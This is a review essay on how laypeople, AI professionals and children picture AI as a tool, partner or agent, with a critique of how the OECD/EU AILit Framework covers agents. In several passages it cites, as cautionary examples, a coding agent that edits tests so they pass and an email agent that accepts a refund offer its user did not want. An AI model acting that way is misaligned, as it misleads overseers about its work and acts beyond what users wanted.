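Most people also seem to think AI is rational. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people rated how either AI or a typical person makes decisions, from 1 (by feeling) to 9 (by reason). AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. A second study, in which 101 people rated both, found a similar result. In a third, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Those who thought they were playing against an AI made choices closer to the economically rational one, which is to accept any offer.

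This belief supports only one of the three tool claims, that AI has no feelings. It is little evidence that people think AI does only what its user makes it do, because they can think of both a calculator and a ruthless negotiator as purely rational. The questions also presupposed that AI makes decisions, so the ratings can't show whether people would have described it that way unprompted.

### What people who work with AI say

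AI professionals have not settled the matter. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined a computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times. The interviewees included managers, data scientists and researchers, and had worked in the field for an average of nine years.

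Three debates recurred in the material, about how to build AI, whether to speed it up or slow it down, and what sort of mind it has, from a passive tool to a humanlike coworker. In 2023 an interviewee called Sergio (the names appear to be for convenience only) dismissed talk of coworkers as a marketing ploy and said, "to me, it's still a tool". Raymond thought one chatbot deserved the status of "an early proto-entity". Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI lab, thought such systems probably had no subjectivity or overarching goal, however capable they became.

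The interviews also show how easily people move from one claim about AI as a tool to another. Paul, who had served on an AI ethics committee, argued that AI couldn't be an agent of evil when "it's just doing as it was told", and that the bad guy was whoever gave the order. He based a claim about who is responsible on a claim about how AI behaves, so his argument works for a system that follows an evil order but not for one that does harm nobody ordered.

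Raymond had the same worry about bad orders but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that a passive tool will help anyone, so people need AI that can refuse. Such an AI would be something like the guide dog that won't step into traffic.

### Tool, servant, assistant or mediator

Kim and colleagues (2023) classify AI's roles more finely than as tool or coworker. They surveyed 727 laypeople about ten roles that AI plays in everyday life and found two dimensions underlying the answers, human involvement and AI autonomy. Together, these dimensions give four kinds of role.

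| | Low AI autonomy | High AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human involvement** | Tool | Assistant |
| **High human involvement** | Servant | Mediator |

"Tool" here means low human involvement, although an ordinary tool such as a hammer needs a person's hand the whole time. So someone who calls AI a tool in conversation may not be using the word in the table's sense. The two axes are more useful than the labels because they separate how much the AI does by itself from how much people take part. An email agent that works through the night with every permission switched on has high autonomy and low human involvement. If it planned and carried out the same steps but discussed each one with its user, it would have high autonomy and high involvement.

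Anthis and colleagues found that people rarely separate the two axes. In their material, AI usually fell on a single line from tool to coworker, and they suggest that public debate may push people to lump the other three roles together. This makes oversight harder to think about, because a single line places a more autonomous AI system further from being a tool but doesn't show how closely a person is watching it.

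Yet when researchers describe an agent to people, many want it to act on its own but also want to stay involved. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant judged nine of 45 scenarios about agents, one from each of nine areas of life, from travel booking to emotional support. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional work. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less if they thought they would miss doing the task themselves. In their own words, participants often described a preference for what the researchers call bounded autonomy, where the agent does much of the work but a person stays involved or has the final say.

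Software developers, who have more experience of agents than most people, drew a similar line. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 responses from 448 developers by the most autonomy the developer would accept for a task, from no AI to full automation. In 74% of responses, the developer would still make the decisions, though AI could often produce the work. In design and in work with people, most developers would accept AI only as support for their own decisions.

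These surveys cover what people would allow an agent to do, not what they expect it to do. A developer may insist on approving every change without knowing that the agent could edit the tests. Researchers also have to explain agents before they can ask about them. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 200 US adults, gave participants definitions and examples at the start, in case they didn't know the terms. This makes the answers easier to compare, but they may partly reflect the definitions.

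### Do experts have the better picture?

A study of 155 users of ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion found that people with less AI literacy tended to picture AI as a tool, while experts tended to picture it as a partner. If experts understand AI better, this looks like evidence that picturing AI as a tool is a beginner's mistake.

The views of people who know a system well deserve some weight. These people have usually seen it do things that a beginner hasn't, and they have had more chances to find out that their first picture of it was wrong.

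But the finding has other explanations. Experts probably use AI more, and for longer tasks with more back and forth, so "partner" may describe how they work with it rather than how they think it behaves. People who already find AI exciting may also be more likely to learn about it, so they may have pictured it as a partner before they became experts. Beginners who ask ChatGPT for a recipe are using it much like a tool, and picturing it as one may be accurate for everything they do with it.

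"Partner" may also mean someone who takes initiative, shares the credit or cares how things turn out. Stable Diffusion turns a description into an image and can't send an email, so a person who considers it a partner can hardly expect it to act in the world unasked. The experts might be right that AI contributes its own ideas but wrong if they also assume that it shares their aims. In that case, thinking of AI as a partner could leave them less careful with an agent than thinking of it as a tool would.

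Sergio, Raymond and Ryan all worked in AI but disagreed, which is another reason for caution. They disagreed mostly about the mind, where technical knowledge helps less than it does with behavior.

In contrast to the 155-user study, Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. They worry that warm, humanlike pictures lead people to trust AI too much. People in their study who used warmer metaphors did trust AI more, but the data can't show which came first. The study also didn't measure how accurate any metaphor was. The genie metaphor fits an agent that accepts a voucher fairly well, because the genie in stories grants a wish by means that the wisher didn't choose and may regret.

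A prediction test like the one with electric circuits could show whether beginners or experts are right, which counting the pictures experts prefer can't do. Researchers would ask both groups to predict what a particular agent would do with a particular task, then run the agent. Both groups might do well on some tasks and badly on others.

### How common is the tool picture?

How many people call AI a tool depends heavily on how researchers ask. When Americans had to come up with a metaphor, 10% chose a tool. When the business students in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor* ticked roles on a list, at least 60% ticked "tool". The studies covered different people and different systems, and some of the students saw an ordinary keyword search. Still, most of the gap probably comes from the question format, because far more people will agree that AI is a tool when offered the word than will think of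 it themselves.

Many people who agree that AI is a tool also accept other descriptions. In *AI in Software Engineering* (2025), developers most often described AI coding products as an assistant (70 developers) or a tool (69), and those who chose one often chose the other. "Mentor", "teacher" and "colleague" formed a separate group. Developers who assigned AI more roles tended to find it more useful and to have tried more products.

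*Aesthetic Experience and Educational Value in Co-creating Art with Generative AI* (2025) reports a survey of 112 people who make art with generative AI, most of them students. In the survey, 69% agreed with the statement "I am the director; AI merely executes instructions." But 41% agreed that they and the AI were equal partners, so at least 11 people agreed with both statements. And 62.5% agreed that the AI's output often exceeded their expectations, so at least 35 people agreed with both that and the "director" statement.

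Those 35 people may not have been confused. An instruction such as "a fox in the snow" leaves almost every detail unspecified, so a system can follow it exactly and still produce a picture nobody had in mind. The same is true of an instruction to an agent, such as "get me a refund". Someone who believes that an agent only follows instructions can still be quite wrong about what it will do if they forget how little their instruction specified.

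The design of a product also affects how people picture it. All the students in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor* saw the same headphones for sale, but some saw them in a list of search results and others in a conversation with a chatbot. About 48% of those with the list fell into the group that mainly pictured the system as a tool, compared with about 21% of those with the chatbot. The chatbot users more often pictured it as an assistant or an advisor. This experiment shows that people can form a different picture of a system without anyone telling them what it is.

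How people picture AI also varies with age, gender and race. In the metaphor study, people over 38 anthropomorphized AI more than younger people did, were more likely to call it a friend, and trusted it more. Younger people more often mentioned search engines, genies, animals and children. Women and people of color gave more anthropomorphic metaphors than men and white people. People of color also trusted AI more than white people did, but women trusted it less than men did, so a humanlike picture doesn't always go with trust.

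There is much less evidence on differences between countries, and most of it is about what people want from AI rather than how they think it works. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* that Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. African American respondents resembled both groups in some ways. People who care less about controlling AI may be less likely to picture it as a tool, but what they want from AI isn't enough to show that.

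People within the same country also want different things from AI. *AI humanizers, pragmatists, skeptics* (Mays and Novozhilova, 2026) divided 601 people into those who expect empathy and social interaction from AI, those who expect cognitive abilities, and those who prefer it to have few human traits and stick to tasks. In an earlier study, *I Am What I Am*, users generally did not want AI as a friend or partner, but those who trusted it with their data were more open to the idea.

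How people picture AI also depends on what they use it for, though less than one might expect from the products' marketing. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, an app that offers an AI companion. Replika users rated their chatbot higher on personhood (3.53) than ChatGPT users did (2.30). But in interviews, users of both products described using them in overlapping roles, as an advisor, a teammate or a companion.

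## How children picture AI

Many children now meet Alexa while they are still working out what is alive, what is a machine and what has a mind. Most adults had settled ideas about this before any machine talked to them. By the time a school teaches children that AI is a tool, they already have a picture of it. Research on robots and voice assistants suggests that this picture changes a good deal between the ages of 4 and 15.

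### Alive, not alive or in between

In the 1920s the psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether things like the sun, the wind and a bicycle were alive, and whether they knew what they were doing. Young children often said yes, a tendency he called animism. He thought children first count anything active as alive, then anything that moves, then only things that move by themselves, and by about 11 or 12, only animals, or animals and plants.

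Piaget probably underestimated young children, at least about machines. Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, reviewed research on beliefs about robots and found that only very young children are at all confused about whether robots are alive. In 2007, Jennifer Jipson and Susan Gelman found that four- and five-year-olds rarely credited a robot dog with biological properties but did credit it with psychological ones. Many children of that age therefore already think that something can have a mind without being alive.

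The sociologist Sherry Turkle watched children play with electronic toys around 1980 for her book *The Second Self*. In one scene, children on a beach accuse Merlin, a toy that plays tic-tac-toe, of cheating. Others answer that it can't cheat because it doesn't know it is cheating. Turkle concluded that computers had changed how children argue about whether something is alive. The children Piaget studied had mostly talked about whether a thing moved by itself, while the children she studied talked about what it knew and felt.

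The best-known later study, *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot showed each child an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then an experimenter interrupted the robot's turn and put it in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, the sessions took place in Seattle in 2007, and the idea came from a scene in a film that the lab had watched together.

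In a 50-minute interview afterwards, the researchers asked the children whether Robovie was a living being. Yes was the answer of 14%, and 48% said no. The other 38% wouldn't commit to either answer and described Robovie as "in between" or as fitting neither category. Kahn and colleagues speculated that such robots are becoming a new category of being. They compared the children to someone asked whether an orange object is red or yellow. The person understands the question, but neither answer is right because mixing the two colors has produced a third.

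Weisman doubts that this is so new. Plants, germs and spirits are also hard to class as either animate beings or inanimate objects, and people have always lived with plants and stories of spirits. Weisman grants that robots may be odd in a different way, because people see them as animate in some respects and inanimate in others, whereas a ghost is arguably neither.

The children's hesitation is also weaker evidence for a new category than it seems. A child who says "in between" may have a third category in mind, or she may think Robovie is a machine with some lifelike features and have had no way to say so. Weisman argues that when people meet a robot, working out what it will do next is more urgent than deciding what kind of thing it is. To predict its behavior, they draw on their ideas about what drives it, such as goals, physical forces or the need for food. On this view, whether a child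 calls Alexa alive matters less than which of these ideas she uses to predict what it will do.

### Intelligence

Children attribute at least four different things to machines: intelligence, feelings, moral standing and goals. The Robovie interviews covered the first three most fully.

| Share of children who agreed | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
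| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote for president | 53% | 27% | 20% |

Belief in Robovie's intelligence fell with age, but it was still common at 15. In other studies, older children were more impressed by machines than younger children were. In 1995 Michael Scaife and Mike van Duuren reported that 5-year-olds thought robots and computers had no brain, while 7- and 11-year-olds thought a robot had one, though not quite like a person's.

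*Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (Druga, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017) describes 26 children aged 3 to 10 playing with Alexa, Google Home, a small wheeled robot called Cozmo and a chatbot called Julie. All the children aged 6 to 10 who rated Alexa thought it was smarter than they were. Among the three- and four-year-olds, only 20% thought so, and 60% thought it was less smart. Each figure comes from a handful of children. The youngest also had trouble making the devices understand them, so they may have rated Alexa as less smart because it kept failing to answer.

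The older children often judged intelligence by how much the device knew. A seven-year-old whom the researchers call Violet asked the assistants about sloths, a subject she knew well, and decided that Google was a bit smarter than Alexa because it answered. This is a sensible way to test a search engine, but Violet would learn little about an agent from it, because an agent that knows all about airline policy may still accept the wrong refund.

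### Feelings and fair treatment

Older children are less likely than younger ones to think that machines have feelings. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot called Nao. The children watched a short video of each and answered questions such as whether it could get scared, and if so how much. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3. The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers called experience, mind and moral treatment.

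Nao averaged 0.83 for experience, which covered feelings and sensations such as pain and hunger, while Roomba averaged only 0.35. Experience scores for the three machines dropped by about 0.2 with each year of the children's age. Alexa scored about as high as Nao for mind, which included thinking and knowing good from bad, and Roomba scored lower. Mind scores also fell with age, by 0.16 a year.

Children thought it was about equally wrong to hit or yell at any of the three machines, scoring each close to 1.9, even though they thought Nao felt much more than Roomba did. So they were probably not thinking only of the machines' feelings. The Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' account of the study quotes one 10-year-old who said that yelling might break the microphone sensors and another who thought the robot would "actually feel really sad."

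Kahn and colleagues had tried to separate these motives. They counted a child's answer as a moral judgment only if the child said that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right, that it would still be wrong in a country where everyone did it, and that the reason was fairness or Robovie's welfare. By this standard, 31% of the children made a moral judgment about putting Robovie in the closet and 74% about putting a person there, while all of them thought it was fine to put a broom there.

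Yet only 14% said that a person couldn't own Robovie, and only 11% said that a person couldn't sell it. So most of these children thought that Robovie had feelings and that someone could buy it, which is close to what Aristotle meant by a living tool.

One objection to all these studies is that the children were only pretending. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 2008 that people treat robots much as they treat characters in a play, and Severson and Carlson (2010) asked whether children believe robots have minds or only pretend they do. Severson then tested this by asking children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel. They said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo.

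Newer evidence leaves more room for doubt. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) gave 151 children aged 5 to 10 four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Sharing meant giving up tokens they could have exchanged for a prize, which should have discouraged pretending. Children gave the robot about as much as they gave the boy, but also about as much as they gave the bear, and some gave tokens to the rock. An experimenter was watching, so children may have shared partly to look generous. Children who thought a recipient had more of a mind shared more with it, which suggests that they meant at least part of what they said.

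### Goals and acting alone

Researchers have asked far fewer questions about goals, although a child's beliefs about goals would matter most if she had to monitor an agent. According to Weisman's review, people of all ages readily treat robots as agents that plan, remember and reason. But researchers usually ask about planning as one item in a list of mental abilities, and then average the answers across the list.

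In Reinecke and colleagues' first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 rated a boy, a robot or a bear on planning, self-control, memory and communication. On a scale from 0 to 3, the robot scored 2.19, close to the boy's 2.26 and far above the bear's 0.90. Adults who answered the same questions gave the robot 1.79. For feelings such as fear and hunger, the robot scored 1.75 among children but only 0.34 among adults.

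As people grow up, they seem to stop believing in a robot's feelings but keep much of their belief in its agency. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach children about agents without teaching them that agents feel, because most adults evidently separate the two beliefs. However, the study can't show when children learn to separate planning from feeling, because the later experiments, which tracked changes with age, kept only self-control and telling right from wrong as measures of agency.

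Flanagan and colleagues came closest to asking about independent action. For instance, they told children that someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom and that it was now cleaning the bedroom. They then asked whether it had to do that or could choose to do something else. Between 54% and 58% of answers, depending on the machine, were that it could choose. The odds of this answer fell by 37% with each year of age, while the odds of saying that the machine acted "on purpose" rose by 61%.

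The researchers point out that "on purpose" may mean "by design" when people talk about machines, which could reconcile these two trends. Older children would then be saying that Roomba does what its makers meant it to do and can't do anything else. That is a fairly accurate picture of Roomba. It is also close to the claim that a tool does only what its user makes it do, except that here the programmer decides.

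The picture fits AI agents less well. When a coding agent edits a test to make it pass, it has no free will in any sense the children had in mind, and its behavior results from how developers trained it. But nobody wrote a rule telling it to edit the test, and its user may not have wanted it to. A child who has learned that machines "have to" follow their programming could easily conclude that machines never do anything unexpected. The only answers offered in the interview were free choice and compulsion, so the results don't show how many children draw that conclusion.

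When the researchers described a machine hurting someone's toe, almost no children thought it had done so on purpose (7% for Nao and 3% for Roomba). In an earlier study by the same group, children were unsure whether a robot could change its behavior to avoid harming someone. The study couldn't show whether they doubted that the robot would care or that it could work out how to avoid the harm. A robot that doesn't care needs limits on what it may do, while one that can't work out how to avoid harm needs to be more capable. In *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, Flanagan and Kushnir (2022) leave open whether, and how far, children's ideas of free will extend to robots.

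Near the end of each interview in the Robovie study, researchers told the child that another child, whom they had made up, thought a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie. The question was mainly a check, but 81% of the children said the other child was wrong. In fact, researchers were controlling the robot over a wireless network throughout, so most of the children had mistaken something more like a puppet for an independent agent. Fifteen-year-olds were more skeptical than younger children about Robovie's feelings, but they were no more likely to realize that a person was controlling it.

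None of these four studies asked children what a machine would do if its first plan failed, or what it might do while nobody was watching. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the children's answers about how they would supervise an agent.

### Chatbots and talking toys

Robovie needed hidden operators to hold a conversation, but chatbots no longer do. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, published between 2022 and 2025, of people under 18 using chatbots based on large language models (LLMs). Twenty described children forming some kind of social tie with a chatbot, such as treating it as a friend, teacher or playmate. In 12, children explained a chatbot's failures in human terms, for example by suggesting that it had gone silent because it might be tired, scared or dead.

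Eight studies found what Jayathilake and Ma call dual consciousness, where a child knows that a chatbot is a program but treats it as a social being. A child might say that humans programmed it and then ask its favorite color. Jayathilake and Ma regard this as a willing suspension of disbelief rather than confusion, and as some protection against being fooled. Children in two of the studies described a chatbot as made by humans yet able to think for itself. This is the closest example in the review to a child's picture of an agent, and it arguably describes an agent better than "tool" or "friend" does.

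The review also sorts its findings by Piaget's stages of development, but the evidence for comparing the stages is weak. Many of the studies didn't report precise ages, few included children under 6, and most lasted a session or two. The claim that only adolescents deliberately abuse chatbots or treat them as romantic partners rests on a single study.

In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) asked children to design the AI themselves. At summer schools in the southeastern United States, 76 children aged 7 to 9 brought in a favorite toy, described its job, character and rules, and then talked to a chatbot that played the toy. About 41% of the 71 toys with usable designs were meant to help or care for people, for example by doing chores or helping with homework. Others were companions or playmates, and a few had powers such as freezing time.

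The rules were mostly about manners. In 58% of designs the toy must not be rude, bully anyone or say bad words, and in 38% it must not hurt people. These are good rules for a classmate, but a homework helper with access to a child's files would need rules about asking before doing something and leaving certain things alone. The researchers don't describe any rules of those kinds. However, the children had little reason to think about permissions, because the toys could only talk and the worksheets offered banks of words to choose from.

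Once the toys could talk, the children often tested them. Xiao and colleagues classified 61% of the children's messages as attempts to find something out about the toy. A third of these were about who it was, and most of the rest were about what it knew and could do. Children in the 2017 study had tested Alexa and Cozmo in much the same way. The youngest asked about favorite colors and ages, while the older ones asked whether the machines could open doors or jump. One six-year-old asked several of the machines whether it was OK to eat them. Many children already want to know what a machine can do, so teachers could usefully start with that question.

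### What changes children's minds

A product's design clearly affects how children picture it. Two boys in the study by Druga and colleagues thought Cozmo had feelings because it could move its eyes "like a person", while the other devices had no eyes, arms or head. An MIT Media Lab account of the project quotes a seven-year-old who called one of the talking devices a robot "but more capable of feelings". Tamar Kushnir, who worked on the Alexa and Roomba study, told the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences that her team chose those two devices because one talks and the other moves, which gives children different signals about what each can do.

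Making a talking machine look less human may not do much to stop children from treating it as a social being. In ten of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children treated talking trees, emus and even a lagoon this way. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone may be enough to have this effect. Their conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, since many of these characters also had cartoon faces or friendly voices, but it fits the high scores children gave Alexa for having a mind.

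In a 2016 study that Flanagan and colleagues cite, 5- and 7-year-olds thought a robot dog had more emotions and physical sensations, and showed more moral concern for it, when it moved autonomously than when somebody controlled it remotely. Pauketat and colleagues found that adults thought an AI was more autonomous when they read that it was sentient. A teacher who explains that agents act by themselves may therefore need to add that this doesn't mean they feel anything.

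It is unclear how much experience with machines affects children's beliefs about them. Belief in machine minds falls as children get older, which could be because older children have used more devices. But Flanagan and colleagues found that, after accounting for age, the number of kinds of device a child had encountered made no significant difference. Their measure was crude, a parent's count from 0 to 4, and a child can live with a Roomba without learning how it works. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) argues that children's mental models also depend on what they are trying to do and what has worked for them before. If so, a child who only plays songs on Alexa could use it for years without learning anything about its limits.

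There is little direct evidence about how parents' talk changes children's beliefs. In a 2018 study, Druga and colleagues showed 30 parent-child pairs videos of mice and robots solving a maze. Parents and children gave similar answers about which was more intelligent. The children may have picked up their parents' views, but the answers could also be similar because both watched the same videos. In the 2017 study, parents and other adults helped children reword questions that the devices hadn't understood. This taught the children how to get an answer from the devices, but not necessarily what the devices were.

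Building or training a system seems more promising, because it lets children see what people decide and what the machine does with those decisions. In 2021 Druga and Amy Ko reported that children who trained and coded smart programs became more skeptical of how smart such machines are. Dangol's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Designing Interactive AI Literacy Systems that Support Children's Critical and Reflective Engagement*, describes three systems meant to make children question AI.

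With AI Puzzlers, 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved colored grid puzzles and then watched a generative AI try the same ones. It often failed at puzzles they found easy, which surprised and amused them. They could also give it hints and ask it to explain its answer. Over two sessions, they went from spotting mistakes to checking whether the explanation matched the answer. That habit should remain useful, but the demonstration is quickly becoming outdated because newer models can solve most puzzles of this sort.

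CLIP4KIDS, which Dangol used with two classes of 9- and 10-year-olds, lets children set rules for an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. In one activity, the children designed a smart lock to admit friendly monsters they had made. They chose which categories to let in and the minimum confidence the program needed. A 90% threshold shut out even close matches, while a 5% threshold let in almost anything. The program classified one child's monster as "not a monster" with 96% confidence. The children set a limit in advance and then saw what it did, which is part of overseeing any automated system.

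The third system, EcoPrompt, shows how much energy and water AI uses. It includes a farming game in which children can ask an AI farmhand to remove pests, but this does some harm to a lake that all the players share. Some of the 16 children, aged 6 to 12, chose to do without the farmhand even though this made the game harder. They were deciding whether to delegate a task, but they based the decision on environmental harm rather than on what the farmhand might do.

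All three were small design studies rather than controlled experiments. They show that children can reason well about AI while using a system made for that purpose, with adults on hand, but not that the effect lasts or that it changes what children believe about other AI systems. The systems answer questions, sort pictures and perform set tasks, so children don't see an AI choose a series of steps toward a goal.

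Children who design an AI system don't always use the controls it gives them, as the talking toys show. The chatbot often forgot things or stepped out of character, and for some lessons the teachers had it make factual errors on purpose. Children usually responded by correcting it, repeating themselves or testing it again. Few changed its settings, although they could at any time. The software added the saved settings to every message but included only the recent part of the conversation, so telling a toy off might improve its next few replies, while a new rule in the settings would have applied to all later replies.

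## What AI literacy curricula teach about AI as a tool

Children come to school with pictures of AI from Alexa, robots and chatbots, and a growing number of schools now try to give them a more accurate one. The OECD and the European Union set out that picture in detail in the AILit Framework, an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools published in June 2026 as *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. The OECD's online summary defines AI literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that people need to understand AI systems, judge what they produce and use them ethically and creatively.

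The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* calls the framework a common reference for teachers, school leaders and policymakers. Rowe (2026), in a launch post also called *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft. The framework also borrows from many earlier ones and will contribute to an international test of 15-year-olds in 2029. It is therefore a fairly good guide to what educators currently want children to believe about AI, even though schools don't have to follow it.

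The framework lists knowledge, skills and attitudes, and combines them into 19 competences. Seven are about engaging with AI, four about creating with it, four about managing it and four about shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced expectations, each with a classroom activity.

### "A non-human tool"

The plainest statement that AI is a tool appears in a competence on how to describe AI. At the basic level, learners know that AI is "a non-human tool" that produces outputs from patterns in data and has no real understanding. In the activity for this level, the teacher introduces common phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", and learners pick out the misleading ones, explain what is wrong with them and write better ones. At the intermediate level, they make a poster, video or podcast to correct a myth their classmates believe, such as that AI is always right.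 At the advanced level, they explain how different systems work without giving them human traits or abilities.

Of the three tool claims, this is mainly the one about the mind. None of the 19 competences teaches that AI does only what its user makes it do, and some of the text suggests otherwise. Learners study cases in which using AI has effects the user never intended, such as a shopping tool that finds discounts by going through someone's browsing history. In the pages on attitudes, learners are asked to try a new approach when AI systems behave unpredictably.

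Still, a pupil could easily pick up the claim about behavior too. In the advanced activity, learners practice explaining AI tools by "focussing on programmed processes rather than human qualities". That description fits a calculator better than a language model, which gets most of its behavior from training. Another competence does cover this difference, by having learners compare calculators, traffic lights and thermostats, which follow set rules, with image recognition and translation, which learn from examples. But someone who remembers only the phrase "programmed processes" may conclude, like the older children in the Roomba study, that a machine has to do what its makers told it to.

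### Agents in the glossary

The framework's introduction notes that there are many types of AI and describes two. According to the German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026), generative AI creates new content, while predictive AI finds patterns in existing data and forecasts what is likely to happen next. Its examples of generative AI are chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. An email agent would presumably count as generative too, since it runs on a language model. But a teacher who read only this page would learn that such systems can write messages, and not that they can also send them, for example to an airline.

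The term "AI agent" appears in the glossary, but not in the competences, the pages on attitudes or the annexes. The glossary defines AI agents as advanced systems designed to reason autonomously, and to plan and carry out complex tasks, on the basis of high-level goals. This is a good definition, but learners doing the "AI thinks" exercise might object to several of its words, such as "reason", "plan" and "goals".

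Timing partly explains the gap. The consultation ran from May to October 2025, when far fewer people had used an agent than have now. The drafters' summary of the comments lists five themes, none of them about agents: self-reflection, learners' control over AI, healthy skepticism, the environment, and levels of difficulty.

The drafters might also answer that they left agents out on purpose, because they wanted to teach things that would stay true as AI changes, and a framework that covered each new kind of product would soon be out of date. That is a reasonable aim, but they did cover AI companions, which are chatbots designed for personal conversation. A long boxed passage warns about them and cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used one. Companions, unlike agents, were probably a visible problem in teenagers' lives when the drafters were writing.

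A teacher who wanted to explain agents could still find useful material in the framework. The introduction quotes the definition in the European Union's AI Act, under which AI systems operate with varying degrees of autonomy and may adapt after they go into use. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, they work out how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments. This describes the email agent fairly well. One of the framework's own knowledge statements seems to be a simplified version of the definition. It keeps the varying autonomy but omits the objectives and leaves decisions out of the list of outputs.

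Another knowledge statement explains reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by feedback and rewards. The boxed passage on companions explains that AI systems produce results that are statistically likely to reach an objective or earn a reward, without consciousness, understanding or intention. That comes close to what a pupil would need to make sense of a coding agent that edits a test to make it pass. She could see that the system pursues a result but doesn't need to want anything to do so. However, the rest of the passage is about emotional attachment, and no classroom activity covers learning from rewards.

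The framework doesn't always call AI a tool, either. The domain on creating with AI is subtitled "Use AI as a creative partner while maintaining human agency", and a member of the expert group compares a well-used language model to a thought partner. The framework's collaboration skill includes giving AI regular feedback and coordinating shared tasks with it. "Partner" humanizes AI at least as much as "thinks" does, so students could reasonably apply the exercise on misleading phrases to the framework's own headings.

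Calling AI both a "tool" and a "partner" may be less of a contradiction than it seems. The framework uses "tool" to describe what AI is and "partner" to describe how pupils should work with it. A person can discuss ideas with a chatbot without believing that it shares her aims. But the framework doesn't explain this distinction, and it matters which word a pupil has in mind when she hands over a task.

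### Managing AI

The "Manage AI" domain has the most to do with oversight. Its introduction describes learners as carefully considering "how work is delegated from humans to AI tools". Delegating a task means letting another party decide how to do it, which people don't usually do with a tool. The table lists the domain's four competences, with the advanced expectation and activity for each.

| Competence | What advanced learners do | Activity |
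|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use AI for a task | Weigh how complex the task is and how much human judgment it needs against the ethics of using AI | Go through the steps of writing an essay and choose which ones AI could help with |
| Choose a suitable kind of AI | Consider the data available, transparency, efficiency and likely effects | Argue in a class debate for set rules, machine learning or no AI at all in cases such as route planning |
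| Break a problem into parts that AI could automate or support | Assign each step according to what humans and AI do well | Make the same product with and without AI, then revise who does what |
| Monitor and evaluate AI use along the way | Set checkpoints, measure progress against criteria and change the roles if necessary | Run a publicity campaign on a local issue, pausing to check AI-written messages against its goals |

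Most of this would be useful to someone using an agent. The woman who wanted a refund would have done better if she had decided beforehand which steps to keep for herself and set a checkpoint before the agent accepted anything. At the intermediate level of the monitoring competence, learners also know when to redirect an AI system or do the work themselves.

The activities show a narrower idea of what there is to manage. In nearly all of them, AI produces a text, a picture or a suggestion, then stops so that pupils can look at it. The same is true of a competence in the domain on engaging with AI, in which learners decide whether to accept, revise or reject AI's output. They check a maths solution against the method their teacher taught, or look up whether the restaurants that AI recommends to a tourist exist. These are good habits, but learners practise them after the AI has finished and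 before its output has had any effect.

Two activities go further. In one, the class watches short videos of self-driving cars, compares their decisions with what a human driver might do, and discusses when human judgment should override the algorithm. This activity comes closest in the domain to overseeing an agent, because the car acts in the world and can't wait for someone to approve each turn of the wheel. In the other, a classmate plays a robot that sorts pictures of trash by the class's criteria, and the class sees what the "robot" does with items the criteria don't cover. The activity is meant to introduce the difference between rules and machine learning, but it could also show pupils how much their instructions leave open.

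In the domain on shaping AI, learners practice another useful habit, which is to define what would count as success for an AI system before testing it with different inputs and users. Whether all these competences are enough to prepare someone for agents depends on what overseeing an agent involves.

### Other frameworks

Educators use the word "tool" in more than one sense. In 2025, Xingjian Gu and Barbara Ericson reviewed 124 studies of AI literacy and found three views of AI. In the technical view, students learn how AI works. In the tool view, they learn to use it well. In the sociocultural view, they learn how AI and society affect each other. "Tool" here refers to a choice about what to teach, so a course that takes this view need not claim that AI has no goals. A lesson on writing better prompts takes the tool view even if the teacher describes the chatbot as highly intelligent. The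 AILit Framework combines all three views, but none of them focuses mainly on AI systems that act for someone. This may be one reason agents have no obvious place in AI literacy.

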